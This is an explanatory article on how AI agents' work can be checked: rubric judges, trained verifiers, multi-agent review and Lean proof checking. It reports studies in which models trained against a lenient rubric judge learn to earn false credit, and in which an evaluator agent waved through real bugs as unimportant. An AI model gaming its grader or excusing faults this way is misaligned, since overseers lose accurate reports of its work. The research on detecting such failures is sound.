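While working at OpenAI, Jan Leike argued more broadly in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* that checking work is easier than doing it. Spectators can tell who is winning a match they couldn't play in, customers can compare phones they couldn't build, and employers judge their staff in far less time than the staff spend working. He also cites NeurIPS, a large AI conference, where writing a paper takes perhaps 1,000 hours and reviewing it takes about 12 hours in total, yet two separate committees agreed on whether to accept a paper 77% of the time.

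That agreement is less impressive than it sounds, because conferences reject most papers. If each committee accepted a quarter of the papers at random, the two would still agree on 62.5% of them. The committees could also agree on a paper and both be wrong about the quality of the research.

Leike and Wei both give counterexamples to the general rule that checking work is easier than doing it. Leike points out that writing your own signature is easier than telling whether a scribble is yours. Wei says that checking every claim in an essay may take longer than writing it. He also gives the example of a diet of only bison and broccoli, which takes seconds to suggest but years to test.

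#### Checks that must hold for every input

Some checks are hard because they have to rule out every possible failure. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can tell, for every possible program, whether it will ever stop, even though it is easy to write a program that does, such as one that prints a word and ends. Similarly, a security reviewer who calls a program safe has to be right about all of it, because an attacker needs only one hole.

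*A Note on the Hardness of Verifying and Generating Reductions* (2026) gives a formal example. A reduction is a program that translates one kind of problem into another while keeping the answer the same. To check a proposed reduction, a verifier has to establish that it keeps the answer the same for every input of a given length. In general, this adds a layer of difficulty beyond that of the original problems.

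People who delegate work can avoid some of these cases by sending back anything too obscure to follow or asking for a proof along with it, so they don't need a method that handles every conceivable program. They can also hire a second reviewer to look for flaws, since a flaw is often easy to confirm once it has been pointed out. This approach is weaker against work that looks clear but hides a mistake, and confirming some flaws doesn't show that none remain.

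#### The refrigerator and the yellow connector

John Wentworth, who writes about AI safety on the forum LessWrong, thinks such hidden failures are normal. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), he argues that most of the goods in his house are probably worse than they could be in ways he never noticed when he bought them. He can't check whether a refrigerator is the best one for him because he can't state exactly what he wants from it. Even a supposed proof that it was the best wouldn't help, since he couldn't tell whether the proof's assumptions about his values were right.

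In the discussion below the post, he describes a product built by 100 people that works only if each does their part correctly. When the product fails at launch, the worker who made a yellow connector can't tell whether it caused the failure. In another of his examples, a contractor delivers part of an app as a large piece of code. Stating precisely what the code should do could take as much effort as writing it.

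One commenter replied that a buyer doesn't need the best refrigerator. Delegation is worthwhile if choosing among finished products and living with their faults is less trouble than building one. This argument works well for refrigerators but is less reassuring for the app, because one overlooked security hole could cost more than hiring the contractor saved.

An agent loop, however, needs a check that takes little time and effort in absolute terms, so how checking compares with doing the work is only partly relevant. The NeurIPS reviews took about 1% of the effort of writing a paper, but an agent that waited 12 hours for feedback after every draft would get only 14 rounds in a week.

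### Who pays for a cheap check?

Preparation can make answers easy to check. As Wei explains, a maths problem with an answer key takes almost no time to mark, and if a coding exercise has a thorough test suite, the marker doesn't need to read the code. Sometimes preparation helps only a little. A list of famous Dutch footballers would speed up checking answers to "Name a Dutch soccer player", but it might omit a correct answer.

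Preparation pays off only if people use the check often enough. Suppose it costs F dollars to build, a person charges m dollars to review one piece of work, and the automatic check costs c dollars to run. If both are equally accurate, the automatic check saves money once the number of pieces n satisfies:

```
n > F / (m − c)
```

In a made-up example, an automatic check for insurance claims costs $50,000 to build and $1 per claim to run, while a human review costs $40. The check would pay for itself after about 1,280 claims. An insurer with 10,000 claims a month would reach that number in about four days, while a small firm with 20 claims a year would need 64 years. The calculation leaves out maintenance, which can be expensive if the rules change every year.

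Programmers largely avoided the problem of paying for automatic checks because they wrote tests for their own use, and open-source projects published them with their code. An insurer that spends $50,000 building a check has less reason to share it with rivals. A model developer can spread the cost over far more users, but it also needs far more material. Mechanize, a company that builds training environments, explains in *how bad data teaches models to write* that a training environment has the same parts as an evaluation, but that training requires many more environments, which affects the price buyers will pay. Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink expect automation only where people do a task often enough to cover the fixed cost, and note that low wages weaken the case for investing.

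If nobody builds an automatic check, whoever receives the work has to check it, and AI already produces work faster than people can verify it, as Murray writes for MIT Sloan.

Having models write the checks would reduce the work for people, but Chen and colleagues found serious errors when they tried this for small programming exercises. The models judged fairly well whether a given program was correct, scoring 0.74 to 0.90, where 1 is perfect. However, their test suites accepted only 19% to 42% of correct programs. The models usually chose inputs that could expose bugs but got the expected outputs wrong.

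The team filtered out most of the bad suites by discarding any that rejected a known correct solution. This cut the false rejection rate from between 58% and 92% to 5% or less, but left only 5% to 39% of the suites. Running a correct program to get the right outputs then made 3 to 11 times as many suites usable. Both methods require a correct solution in advance, and few kinds of office work come with a program that can compute the right answer.

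The models were mostly older open-weight ones, and they had to write each test suite in one go without reasoning first. Letting GPT-5.1 reason did not improve its test suites, though it could then list acceptable answers about as well as it judged them if a simple rule defined the list.

### Are coding agents a misleading template?

Haldar concludes that coding agents are a poor model for agents in general. Few other fields have software's quick feedback or developers who use their own product every day. A marketing team may learn only months later whether customers responded, and a client may learn only years later whether legal advice was good. He thinks most other fields need better workflows, meaning fixed sequences of steps in which a model helps with some steps but doesn't choose what comes next.

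The main advantage of an agent loop is that the model can change course when something unexpected happens. A fixed workflow lacks this flexibility, but it lets people design a check for each step in advance. A company that processes thousands of similar invoices may well prefer a fixed workflow. Spotify used scripts for routine migrations and an agent for the rest.

The main reply to Haldar is that much office work can be turned into code. For example, an agent reconciling two spreadsheets can write a small program that matches the transactions and lists whatever is left over, instead of comparing them row by row. It can then run the program on last year's records, for which the accountants already know the answer. Kim makes the related point that a task with only a weak check overall may contain smaller problems with strong checks, and an agent could devise those checks while it works.

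The ratings by Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink give this reply some support. On a scale from 0 to 100, computing and mathematical occupations averaged 56.1 and office support occupations 53.2. Payroll clerks scored 75.2 and tax preparers 70.9. Chief executives ranked lower than they did on older measures of exposure to AI. The ratings are language models' estimates of how feasible training would be, so they don't show that agents already do this work well.

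Code can check only part of most professional tasks. A program can confirm that a marketing budget adds up, but not that customers will like the campaign. It can confirm that a payment appears in both the ledger and the bank statement, but that doesn't show the company owed the money. People may also trust the whole document just because the parts a program could check were right.

In the same ratings, checking appears to be only one of several barriers. Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink scored each task that needs no physical work on eight features, from 1 (unsuitable for training) to 10 (ideal). Verification averaged 5.2, the second-lowest score. The lowest, 4.4, was for variability, which reflects how much a task differs from case to case and how broad a knowledge it requires. But tasks that scored well on one feature tended to score well on most others, and a single common factor accounted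 for 69% of the variation. If that pattern is real, the jobs that are easiest to check also tend to be more uniform and easier to simulate, so it would be hard to tell from a comparison between occupations which of these advantages made the difference.

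## Can a rubric or a second model replace a test?

When no program can check a piece of work, developers often have a judge model grade it against a rubric, which is a written list of criteria. A judge model takes minutes to review work that would take a senior lawyer an afternoon, and many copies can run at once, but their verdicts may still be wrong.

For a legal memo, a firm could set up the substitute in four steps:

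1. Experienced lawyers write the criteria. "The memo is thorough" gives a judge little to work with. "The memo covers every ruling on this point by the state's highest court" is much easier to apply.
2. The lawyers grade some old memos, and the firm adds these to the judge's instructions as examples. It then compares the judge's grades on other memos with the lawyers' and corrects the instructions where they differ.
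3. The judge inspects each new memo with tools, for example by opening the cited rulings and searching for missing ones.
4. The judge's critique goes back to the agent, which revises the memo until it passes or reaches a limit on rounds.

Such a loop still fails if the judge is too lenient.

### A loop for good taste

In March 2026, Anthropic published an engineer's account of a loop of this kind for a task with no right answer, designing web pages. One Claude agent built a page and another graded it on four criteria:

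- Design quality: do the colours, typography and layout form a coherent whole?
- Originality: does the page show deliberate choices, or does it rely on templates and AI habits such as purple gradients over white cards?
- Craft: are the spacing, contrast and type sizes technically sound?
- Functionality: can visitors find their way around and complete tasks?

The engineer gave more weight to design quality and originality because Claude already did well on the other two criteria. Graded examples brought the evaluator's judgments closer to the engineer's. In each round, the evaluator opened the live page in a browser, took screenshots, scored the page and wrote a critique. The builder then refined the design or, if the scores were poor, tried a different style. A run lasted 5 to 15 rounds and took up to four hours.

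Scores rose at first and then levelled off. Later pages tended to be better overall, but the engineer regularly preferred a version from the middle of a run to the last one, so it makes sense to keep every version and let a person choose. Stopping early also risks missing a better design. In a run for a fictional Dutch art museum, the ninth version was polished but predictable. In the tenth round, the builder discarded it and made a three-dimensional room with paintings on the walls and doorways to other galleries.

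Both agents could read the criteria, and even before the evaluator graded anything, the first version of a page was noticeably better than one made without them. So some of the improvement came from better instructions. The wording also had unintended effects. For example, the phrase "the best designs are museum quality" made the pages look more alike. All of this is based on the impressions of one person, who had also shaped how the evaluator judged pages.

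#### An evaluator that excused faults

For whole applications, the engineer added a planner that expanded a short request into a specification. Before each stage, the builder and the evaluator agreed on what the finished work should do. The evaluator then clicked through the running program, and the stage failed if the score on any criterion fell below its threshold.

One request was for a program for making retro video games. A single agent produced an editor that looked right, but nothing in the game responded to the controls. The full harness cost over 20 times as much and produced a game the engineer could play, although a wall too high to jump over blocked the way. The planner had also expanded the request to 16 features, so the comparison can't show how much of the improvement came from the evaluator.

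At first the evaluator was a poor tester. Its tests were often superficial, and when it found real faults, it dismissed them as unimportant and approved the work. The engineer read its logs, looked for verdicts that seemed wrong and rewrote its instructions. This took several rounds, and some bugs in less prominent features still got through. Even so, the engineer found it far easier to make a separate evaluator sceptical than to make the builder critical of its own work.

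The first version of this harness used Claude Opus 4.5. With the stronger Opus 4.6, the evaluator became unnecessary on tasks the model could do reliably alone, but it still helped on harder ones. In a run that took about four hours and $124, the agents built a music production program. The evaluator found that users couldn't drag clips along the timeline and that the record button captured no sound. Because Claude can't hear, its critique was less useful for judging the music.

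This pattern fits the break-even rule for revision, since better first drafts leave less to repair.

### Rubrics as a training reward

A rubric can also supply the reward in training, which would extend reinforcement learning to fields without tests or answer keys. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Rubrics as Rewards*, with about 20,000 questions each in medicine and science. For each question, a language model turned a reference answer into 7 to 20 criteria. The model in training, Qwen2.5-7B, wrote 16 answers to the question, and GPT-4o-mini graded them against these criteria. The rest of the training was ordinary GRPO, which developers also use with software tests.

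One question asks how much sodium bicarbonate a patient with severely acidic blood should receive in the first four hours. The standard formula gives 780 milliequivalents, but the reference answer recommends about 150, because correcting the acidity too quickly is dangerous. Suppose an answer recommends the full 780. The table shows how a strict and a lenient judge might grade it, using the weights from the experiment:

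| Criterion | Weight | Strict judge | Lenient judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the right formula | 1.0 | Yes | Yes |
| Recommends about 150 | 1.0 | No | No |
| Explains why the first correction should be partial | 0.7 | No | No |
| Shows the calculation, then notes the safer dose | 0.7 | No | Yes |
| Uses the patient's weight and blood values accurately | 0.7 | Yes | Yes |
| Says that the acidosis is severe and calls for caution | 0.3 | No | Yes |
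| Mentions the risk of correcting too quickly | 0.9 | No | No |
| Score | | 32% | 51% |

The score is the total weight of the satisfied criteria divided by the total weight of all criteria:

```
R = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + w_k·c_k) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + w_k)
```

Here w is a criterion's weight, and c is 1 if the judge considers it satisfied and 0 otherwise. A software test is the special case with a single criterion that a program can check. Gunjal and colleagues also tried showing the judge the whole rubric and asking for one score from 1 to 10. This version did best overall, perhaps because fixed weights are hard to choose well.

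Training with a rubric raised results by up to 31% on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with grading criteria written by doctors, compared with training on a judge's overall scores without a rubric. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions, the gain was up to 7%. Both figures are relative gains, not percentage points.

Much of the benefit came from the experts' reference answers. In a smaller experiment on 1,000 HealthBench conversations, training on a judge's scores alone gave a result of 23.9%. Giving the judge a reference answer raised this to 31.7%. Rubrics that a model wrote without a reference answer did about as well, at 32.0%, while model-written rubrics based on reference answers reached 35.9%, slightly more than rubrics written by people (34.8%).

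The GPQA-Diamond result is more convincing because those questions have an answer key. On HealthBench, GPT-4o-mini graded both the training answers and the final results, so the trained model may partly have learned to write answers that GPT-4o-mini scores highly.

#### How models exploit a rubric

Three members of that team later helped test this possibility. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained the instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-7B with either GPT-4o-mini or the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B as the judge. Three leading models from different companies then graded the same answers with the same rubrics. Every 25 training steps, the researchers counted how many of the criteria newly credited by the training judge were rejected by all three outside judges.

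With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, the rejected share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend. Before training, GPT-4o-mini had wrongly credited only about 10% of medical criteria and 20% of science criteria. Those two error rates cover all criteria, not just new credits, so they are not directly comparable with the rejected shares. Still, a judge's accuracy on ordinary work seems to be a poor guide to its accuracy on work that a model has learned to tailor to it.

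The damage also showed on HealthBench. The model trained with GPT-4o-mini scored highest at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450, even though its training reward kept rising.

Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 53,447 of these false credits into three groups. In 36%, the judge gave credit when the answer met only part of a criterion that required several things, as the lenient judge did in the bicarbonate example. In 35%, it credited something the answer had only implied or left out. In the other 29%, the answer was on the right topic but missed the exact point. GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these errors as GPT-OSS-120B, but the split among the three groups was nearly the same.

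Training with a stronger judge solved only part of the problem. Judges using the rubrics still preferred the trained model's answers, while judges without rubrics preferred the original model's. The trained model's answers had become more complete but less accurate, concise and relevant. Most criteria rewarded including particular content, so the training rarely rewarded leaving anything out. Even a perfectly accurate judge would not fix this, because it can only apply the criteria it is given.

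*MetaRubric* (2026) describes a related weakness, "vacuous credit", which a judge gives for empty assurances or generic safety advice when the required content is entirely missing. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points to judges' known preferences for long answers, flattery and statements that the answer is correct. When the judge's score is used as the reward, any such preference becomes part of what the model is trained on.

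*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) criticises the weighted sum because an answer can make up for failing a critical criterion by meeting easy ones, which is how the dangerous bicarbonate answer could earn half marks. One alternative is to group criteria so that an answer earns nothing unless it meets them all. The thresholds in Anthropic's application harness served a similar purpose.

Developers can watch for exploitation by grading the same answers with a second, stronger judge from another model family. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) does this every 20 training steps. If one judge is consistently more generous, the gap between their scores stays constant, so a widening gap suggests that the model is learning to exploit the training judge. The second judge can be wrong too, and the two may share some errors.

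Combining a rubric with exact checks may help as well. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, cites a study in which using automatic checks for questions with definite answers and rubrics for open-ended ones worked better than using either alone. In the bicarbonate example, a program could check the recommended dose, and the judge would only have to grade the explanation.

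### Blind spots shared with the author

A judge may miss a mistake for the same reason that the author made it. This is most likely when both are the same model, as they are in *TMAS* (Wu, Jing and colleagues, 2026), a system for solving hard maths problems. In each of up to 20 rounds, copies of a model write eight solutions and check each one eight times. The system then passes confirmed steps and known mistakes to the next round.

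The researchers ran a small Qwen3 model on 50 difficult olympiad problems, with a verifier scoring its solutions from 0 to 1. The verifier gave a higher average score on problems the system never solved (0.854) than on problems it solved at least once (0.744). Their explanation is that when a problem is beyond the model's ability, the model writes a plausible solution but lacks the knowledge to find the flaw.

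These averages compare different problems, so the verifier may still have scored right solutions above wrong ones for the same problem. After further training, the gap shrank to 0.056, small enough to be due to chance. The scores were no longer clearly misleading, but they still didn't show which problems the system had failed to solve.

Adding more checks of the same kind doesn't help with errors that all of them miss. With a larger Qwen3 model, eight checks per solution worked better than none, but 16 worked slightly worse than eight. A single attempt that differs from the others can help more. In a problem about covering a 2-by-4 board with tiles, the attempts repeatedly allowed a 2-by-1 tile to stand only upright, which gave 6 arrangements instead of 12. In the fifth round, one attempt included the observation that the tile could also lie flat. The system saved this observation, and by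 the eleventh round seven of the eight attempts were right. Without the saved notes, none of the sampled rounds produced a right answer.

Judges may also favour their own output. The engineer at Anthropic saw agents confidently praise their own mediocre work. *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which language models recognised and preferred their own writing. *VERIHARNESS* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that judges tend to make the same errors as other models in their family. Neither team measured how much this affected its results. Using judges from several companies, as Mahmoud and colleagues did, should reduce the problem, though models from different companies can still share mistakes.

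### When agents review one another

Organisations often respond to unreliable work by adding reviewers. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, tested whether this makes teams of agents as safe as a single agent running the same model. In one task, Claude agents built a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The agents worked either alone or in teams of one manager and eight programmers.

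The instructions required a program to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient, but no program could do both. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, and treating 27 of them and nobody else would already cost an average of $1,445 per patient. The agents had to compromise, and the safety score was the share of sepsis cases their program caught.

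Teams usually chose a less safe compromise than single agents. The gap was 59 percentage points for Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, but only about 1 point for Claude Sonnet 4.6. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points. A model's behaviour on its own, or in a team on another task, therefore didn't reliably predict how a team of its copies would behave.

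Srinivasan and colleagues tried a separate reviewer for each programmer, programmers who reviewed one another, and a manager who reviewed everything. They tested each arrangement with ordinary instructions and with instructions to consider the safety of the whole system. None reliably closed the gap. A group chat helped some models on the sepsis task, but it was not reliable either.

The likely reason is that each agent kept to its own part. Teams ran the finished program on real data, noticed harm and tried to fix it less often than single agents did. On the sepsis task, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams across all the models, but the difference fell to 4 points when the researchers accounted for these three behaviours. The same behaviours explained much less of the gap on the news task. Another Claude model identified the behaviours from the agents' records, and it knew how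 each run had ended, which may have biased its judgement.

The best remedy was to make one agent responsible for safety and let it change any file, and to have the manager write down the safety requirements before dividing the work. The study covered only Claude models, but if the result holds more widely, a critique achieves little unless some agent has the duty and the authority to act on it.

### Gathering evidence before judging

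A judge that only reads a finished report has to rely largely on how convincing the report is. VeriHarness gives the judge the source files and tools to check individual claims. The judge has no answer key or rubric and is the same model that did the work.

The agent attempts the task ten times. One copy of the model then looks for points the attempts disagree on and searches the files for evidence. A second copy tries to disprove the points they agree on and looks for requirements that every attempt missed. A third reads both sets of findings, picks the best attempt and lists corrections.

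Suppose the task is to find a company's revenue in its final annual report. Two attempts give 100 million dollars, and a third gives 120 million. The first copy finds that the lower number comes from an outdated draft. The second finds that the report is in euros, so all three attempts have the wrong currency. A majority vote would have chosen the outdated number and missed the currency error.

Shared mistakes of this kind are common. Zhang and colleagues found that when all ten attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at a banking, law or consulting task agreed on a value, that value was wrong 34% of the time. When the attempts disagreed, at least one was right 74% of the time, but the most common value was right only 47% of the time.

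The team compared several ways of using the same ten attempts on five sets of professional and office tasks. The table gives average scores out of 100:

| | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Single attempt | 47.2 | 49.6 |
| Majority vote | 47.5 | 50.4 |
| Judge model picks the best attempt | 47.3 | 50.6 |
| Judge with files and tools, but no set procedure | 49.4 | 51.6 |
| VeriHarness picks an attempt | 51.6 | 53.7 |
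| VeriHarness picks and revises | 53.4 | 56.1 |
| Perfect choice among the ten | 62.7 | 63.1 |

VeriHarness is a useful but weak substitute for a test. It added over 4 points by choosing better among attempts, compared with 0.1 to 1.0 points for an ordinary judge model, but a perfect verifier would have gained more than three times as much from the same attempts.

The judge helped mainly when the attempts disagreed. On the banking, law and consulting tasks, its choice scored 6.1 points above the average attempt when the ten attempts disagreed, and 0.6 points above when they agreed. In about 70% of the shared errors it missed, the judge had correctly confirmed an intermediate result, but the error came in a later step.

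Three of the five task sets were officially graded with rubrics, so an improvement on those could partly reflect the preferences of another judge. But SpreadsheetBench 2 is graded by recalculating the finished spreadsheets and comparing the results, and VeriHarness with revision still gained 4.9 points there with Gemini and 4.2 with Claude. The largest gain was on the banking, law and consulting tasks, where Claude's score rose from 35.8 to 47.5. This is good evidence that a loop can improve professional work without a ready-made test.

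The method is expensive, though. The team spent over $100,000 on about 26,000 attempts, or roughly $4 each, so ten attempts cost about $40 before any checking.

When the judge used its own graded failures to add to its written checking instructions, scores on new tasks rose by a further 6.8 points in banking, law and consulting, and by 3.7 points on spreadsheets. One new instruction was to compare the years in a growth rate's label with the columns in the formula. Someone still had to supply the grades, but only for the practice tasks.

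#### A judge that cannot simply approve

Agent-as-a-Verifier divides the judge's work among six roles, each played by a language model. One lists the claims in the agent's work. Another works out the requirements for a finished result from the task description, without seeing the agent's account, so the agent can't redefine the goal as something easier. A third looks for gaps in those requirements, and the remaining three propose checks, run them and review the evidence.

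None of the six can approve the work by itself. An ordinary program uses the evidence to decide whether the work passes, and a check that crashes or can't run never counts as a pass. The models can still misread the task or choose a bad check, but they can't approve work just because it looks good.

Sun and colleagues tested Agent-as-a-Verifier on 89 command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.1, with five recorded runs per task. It picked a successful run on 80 tasks, while a judge that used the same model to assign numerical scores did so on 74. The maximum possible was 86. The numerical judge gave 77% of the runs on contested tasks a score between 0.45 and 0.55, so tiny differences often decided its choice. The comparison slightly favours the new system, because a tie for first place counted as a success if any of the tied runs had succeeded.

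The system can also send its findings back while an agent is still working. This raised the number of solved tasks in all three test sets:

| | Agent alone | With the verifier |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, research-level maths | 8 of 12 | 11 of 12 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 63 of 87 | 73 of 87 |
| CyberGym, software security | 37 of 50 | 45 of 50 |

The verifier made the runs take about ten times as long, and each task ran only once in each condition. The agent working alone did not get the same extra computing time, so some of the gain may have come from doing more work. All of the tasks had objective scoring, so the results show that a judge does better with evidence, but not that it can recognise a good legal memo.

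A judge model can even catch an error that tests miss. One Terminal-Bench task required a fast program for a matrix calculation whose result had to satisfy a certain equation. An agent's program passed the official tests, which checked the equation on only one random matrix of each size. The judge model tried 4,083 matrices and found one for which the program gave a wrong answer, the kind of counterexample that a better test suite would have contained.

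### Training a better verifier

Instructions on how to check work help a judge only as far as it can recognise flaws. Wu and Raghunathan (2026), in *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement*, trained this ability directly. Their starting point was that a model that can't find the flaw in a solution often can when it also sees a correct solution, because it only has to compare the two.

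One copy of Qwen3-8B received both the attempted solution and the reference solution. A second copy received only the attempt and learned to give the same feedback as the first. After training, the second copy guided another copy of the model through up to 20 rounds of revision without using reference solutions.

On hard maths problems, the trained verifier raised the final success rate from 20.6% to 27.4%. The gains were larger on science questions that the model had failed in all 32 preliminary attempts. The model's first attempt at these questions succeeded 1.5% of the time. Revision with an untrained verifier raised the rate to 2.1%, while revision with the trained verifier raised it to 21.0%. Qwen3-235B, a model about 30 times as large, succeeded 8.0% of the time in a single attempt.

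The untrained verifier gave rising scores over the rounds, while accuracy hardly changed. The trained one gave more accurate verdicts and more useful criticism. To separate these effects, Wu and Raghunathan supplied the correct verdict in every round and changed only the comments. On the hard maths problems, the untrained verifier's comments raised success by 5.2 points compared with just saying that the solution seemed wrong. The trained verifier's comments added another 3.2 points.

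The benefit can also remain after the verifier is removed. The researchers used the verifier's feedback to further train a version of the model that had stopped improving under ordinary training. Its first attempts at the hard maths problems, made without the verifier, then succeeded 47.7% of the time, up from 36.7%.

All of these questions had known answers, and the verifier's training depended on those answers. A law firm has no answer key, but it has finished memos that its partners approved, and these might serve as references. Comparing a new memo with an approved one is harder than comparing two solutions to an equation, because a difference between two memos isn't necessarily a mistake.

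## Which fields outside software have automatic checks?

In some fields outside software, a rule of logic, a calculation, a later event or a measurement can show whether an answer is right without relying on anyone's opinion. In law, by contrast, a firm's approved memos are only a rough guide to whether a new memo is right.

### Mathematics

A proof assistant is a program that checks mathematical proofs written in a formal language. All the formal proofs below use the proof assistant Lean, which began in 2013, according to its creator, Leonardo de Moura (2025).

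Suppose a mathematician wants to prove in Lean that the sum of two even numbers is always even. A number is even if it is twice some whole number. The mathematician starts with two even numbers, 2k and 2m, and has to give a whole number whose double is their sum. The mathematician gives k + m and must then justify the equation 2k + 2m = 2(k + m), for example by citing the distributive law, which Lean's library already contains. A small program called the kernel checks that every step follows from the rules of logic or from something already proved. If the mathematician had given k × m, Lean would have rejected the proof and shown which equation was still unproved. An agent can use that message the way a coding agent uses a compiler error.

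Volunteers wrote much of Mathlib, Lean's shared library of definitions and proofs. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) explains that later researchers can reuse what earlier ones added, so Lean becomes easier to use as the library grows. AI developers could use Mathlib for free, just as they could use the tests of open-source programs.

#### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, is that all the non-trivial zeros of a certain function lie on one line. If it is true, it gives the best possible limit on how far the count of prime numbers can differ from its expected value (Maier, 2026, *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*). On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude.

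In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Alpöge's account of the work. Alpöge had the idea of combining two very different techniques that worked together in a much simpler setting, and he found the right counterpart of that setting for the real problem. Claude then went well beyond him. For example, to study the primes up to a number X, it proposed chaining together √X copies of a construction called a theta lift, or a thousand copies for the primes up to a million. Alpöge's timeline of advances runs from 6 October to 16 November.

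According to Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, written versions of the argument ran to more than 250,000 pages, so Alpöge published only the Lean code, about 17 million lines of it. No person could referee that. Eight days earlier, however, Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, had set out four questions to ask about any such code, in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) answered all four within a day:

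1. Is the formal statement the right one? Mathlib already contained a statement of the hypothesis that experts had vetted.
2. Does the code compile? Dozens of people compiled it and got identical results.
3. Does the code prove that statement? Two independent tools compared the theorem in Alpöge's code with Mathlib's and found that they matched.
4. Is the proof valid? Lean's kernel and several checkers that other people had written in different programming languages all accepted it.

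The third question matters because Lean is very flexible. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* warns that someone can redefine the whole numbers and then "prove" a statement that only looks like a famous theorem. A proof could also assume what it needs as an extra axiom. In *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, Sutherland (2026) found that this proof used only Lean's three standard axioms.

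The fourth question is a safeguard against bugs in the kernel, which had already had at least one. Two of the checkers have formal proofs that they cannot accept a false proof if standard set theory is sound. All of these programs read an exported copy of the proof, so malicious code in the original files could not have interfered with them.

The check needs more computing resources than a typical test suite, but anyone with a large server can repeat it. The exported proof takes up 62 gigabytes. One checker took 28 minutes on 80 processor threads, and the fastest took just over three minutes on 64. People had to judge only the statement being proved, which is a few lines long and relies on definitions that mathematicians had already examined.

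#### When the statement is the weak point

Few theorems have such a convenient statement. Buzzard gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean would accept it as a statement, but nobody could prove it. So a successful proof is some evidence that the statement is right. The evidence is weaker when a mistake makes the theorem too easy, because the wrong statement can still be proved.

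The company Axiom recently announced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, one of the longest theorems in mathematics. The theorem's statement in Lean depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, many of them written by AI. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the most irregular groups. He thinks the strongest evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it.

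A Lean proof may also cover only part of a result. On 4 December 2026 OpenAI published six papers on four-dimensional spaces that have the overall shape of a sphere but differ from the standard sphere in their smooth structure. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) reports that Lean accepted a proof that one such space exists, which is enough to disprove the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. The Lean proof does not cover the papers' further argument that there are infinitely many such spaces.

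#### Proofs in ordinary prose

In its largest release, in October 2026, OpenAI published 722 papers on 372 open problems, out of about 4,000 that it had given to an unreleased model. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* puts the average computing time at the equivalent of three hours of ChatGPT Pro. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, very roughly estimate that this costs $100 to $1,000 per result. By their count, 42% of the results came with a complete formal proof in Lean. OpenAI did not explain in its announcement how it had checked the rest.

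The results without Lean code are less certain. By mid-November OpenAI had withdrawn three papers, none with Lean code, because of a sign error. Leech and colleagues count another 14 proofs that needed repairs, which they consider normal in advanced mathematics. Errors can also spread from one paper to the next. One 62-page proof shows that no algorithm can decide, for every equation with whole-number coefficients, whether it has a solution in fractions. The proof relies on two other results from the same release, so a mistake in either could invalidate it.

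The Lean code also needs checking, because Xena counts about 38 of 290 theorems for which it does not even state the paper's main result. One paper announces a proof of Lech's conjecture, open since 1960, but the code proves only a corollary, and OpenAI had never claimed that it proved more.

Models can help referee ordinary proofs. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, another mathematician posted Alessandro Masullo's 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis, written without AI. Within about eight hours, several readers had used AI models to find problems in it. But when a model finds no problems, that is only weak evidence that a proof is correct. In the olympiad experiment with TMAS, the verifier gave its highest average scores on problems that the system never solved.

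A formal proof may also differ from the written one. Torres describes a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen on OpenAI's result about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow. The paper shows that OpenAI's Lean proof does not correspond to the written proof. In such a case, the theorem can be true even if the written proof is wrong.

Mathematicians also want to know why a theorem holds, which Lean does not check. In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Tao (2026) ranks three AI-assisted results by how well people have digested them and puts the Riemann proof last. In *This is normal bad work*, Huiberts (2026) criticises OpenAI for failing to credit earlier ideas properly and argues that anyone who proves a theorem has a duty to explain it. Still, Lean already affects when people publish. According to the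 blog Computational Complexity (2026), the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster held back a result because he had not yet verified it in Lean.

### Optimisation

In an optimisation problem, a program can calculate how good a solution is, even if nobody knows the best one. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, which Novikov and colleagues described in *AlphaEvolve* (2025), searches for better solutions by changing computer programs:

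1. A person supplies a starting program and a second program that scores its results.
2. AlphaEvolve picks an earlier program from its database, along with a few other good ones for inspiration, and puts them into a prompt.
3. A Gemini model proposes changes to the code.
4. The scoring program runs the new version, and the result goes into the database with its score.
5. The cycle repeats, usually from high-scoring programs but sometimes from unusual ones, so that the search does not get stuck on one idea.

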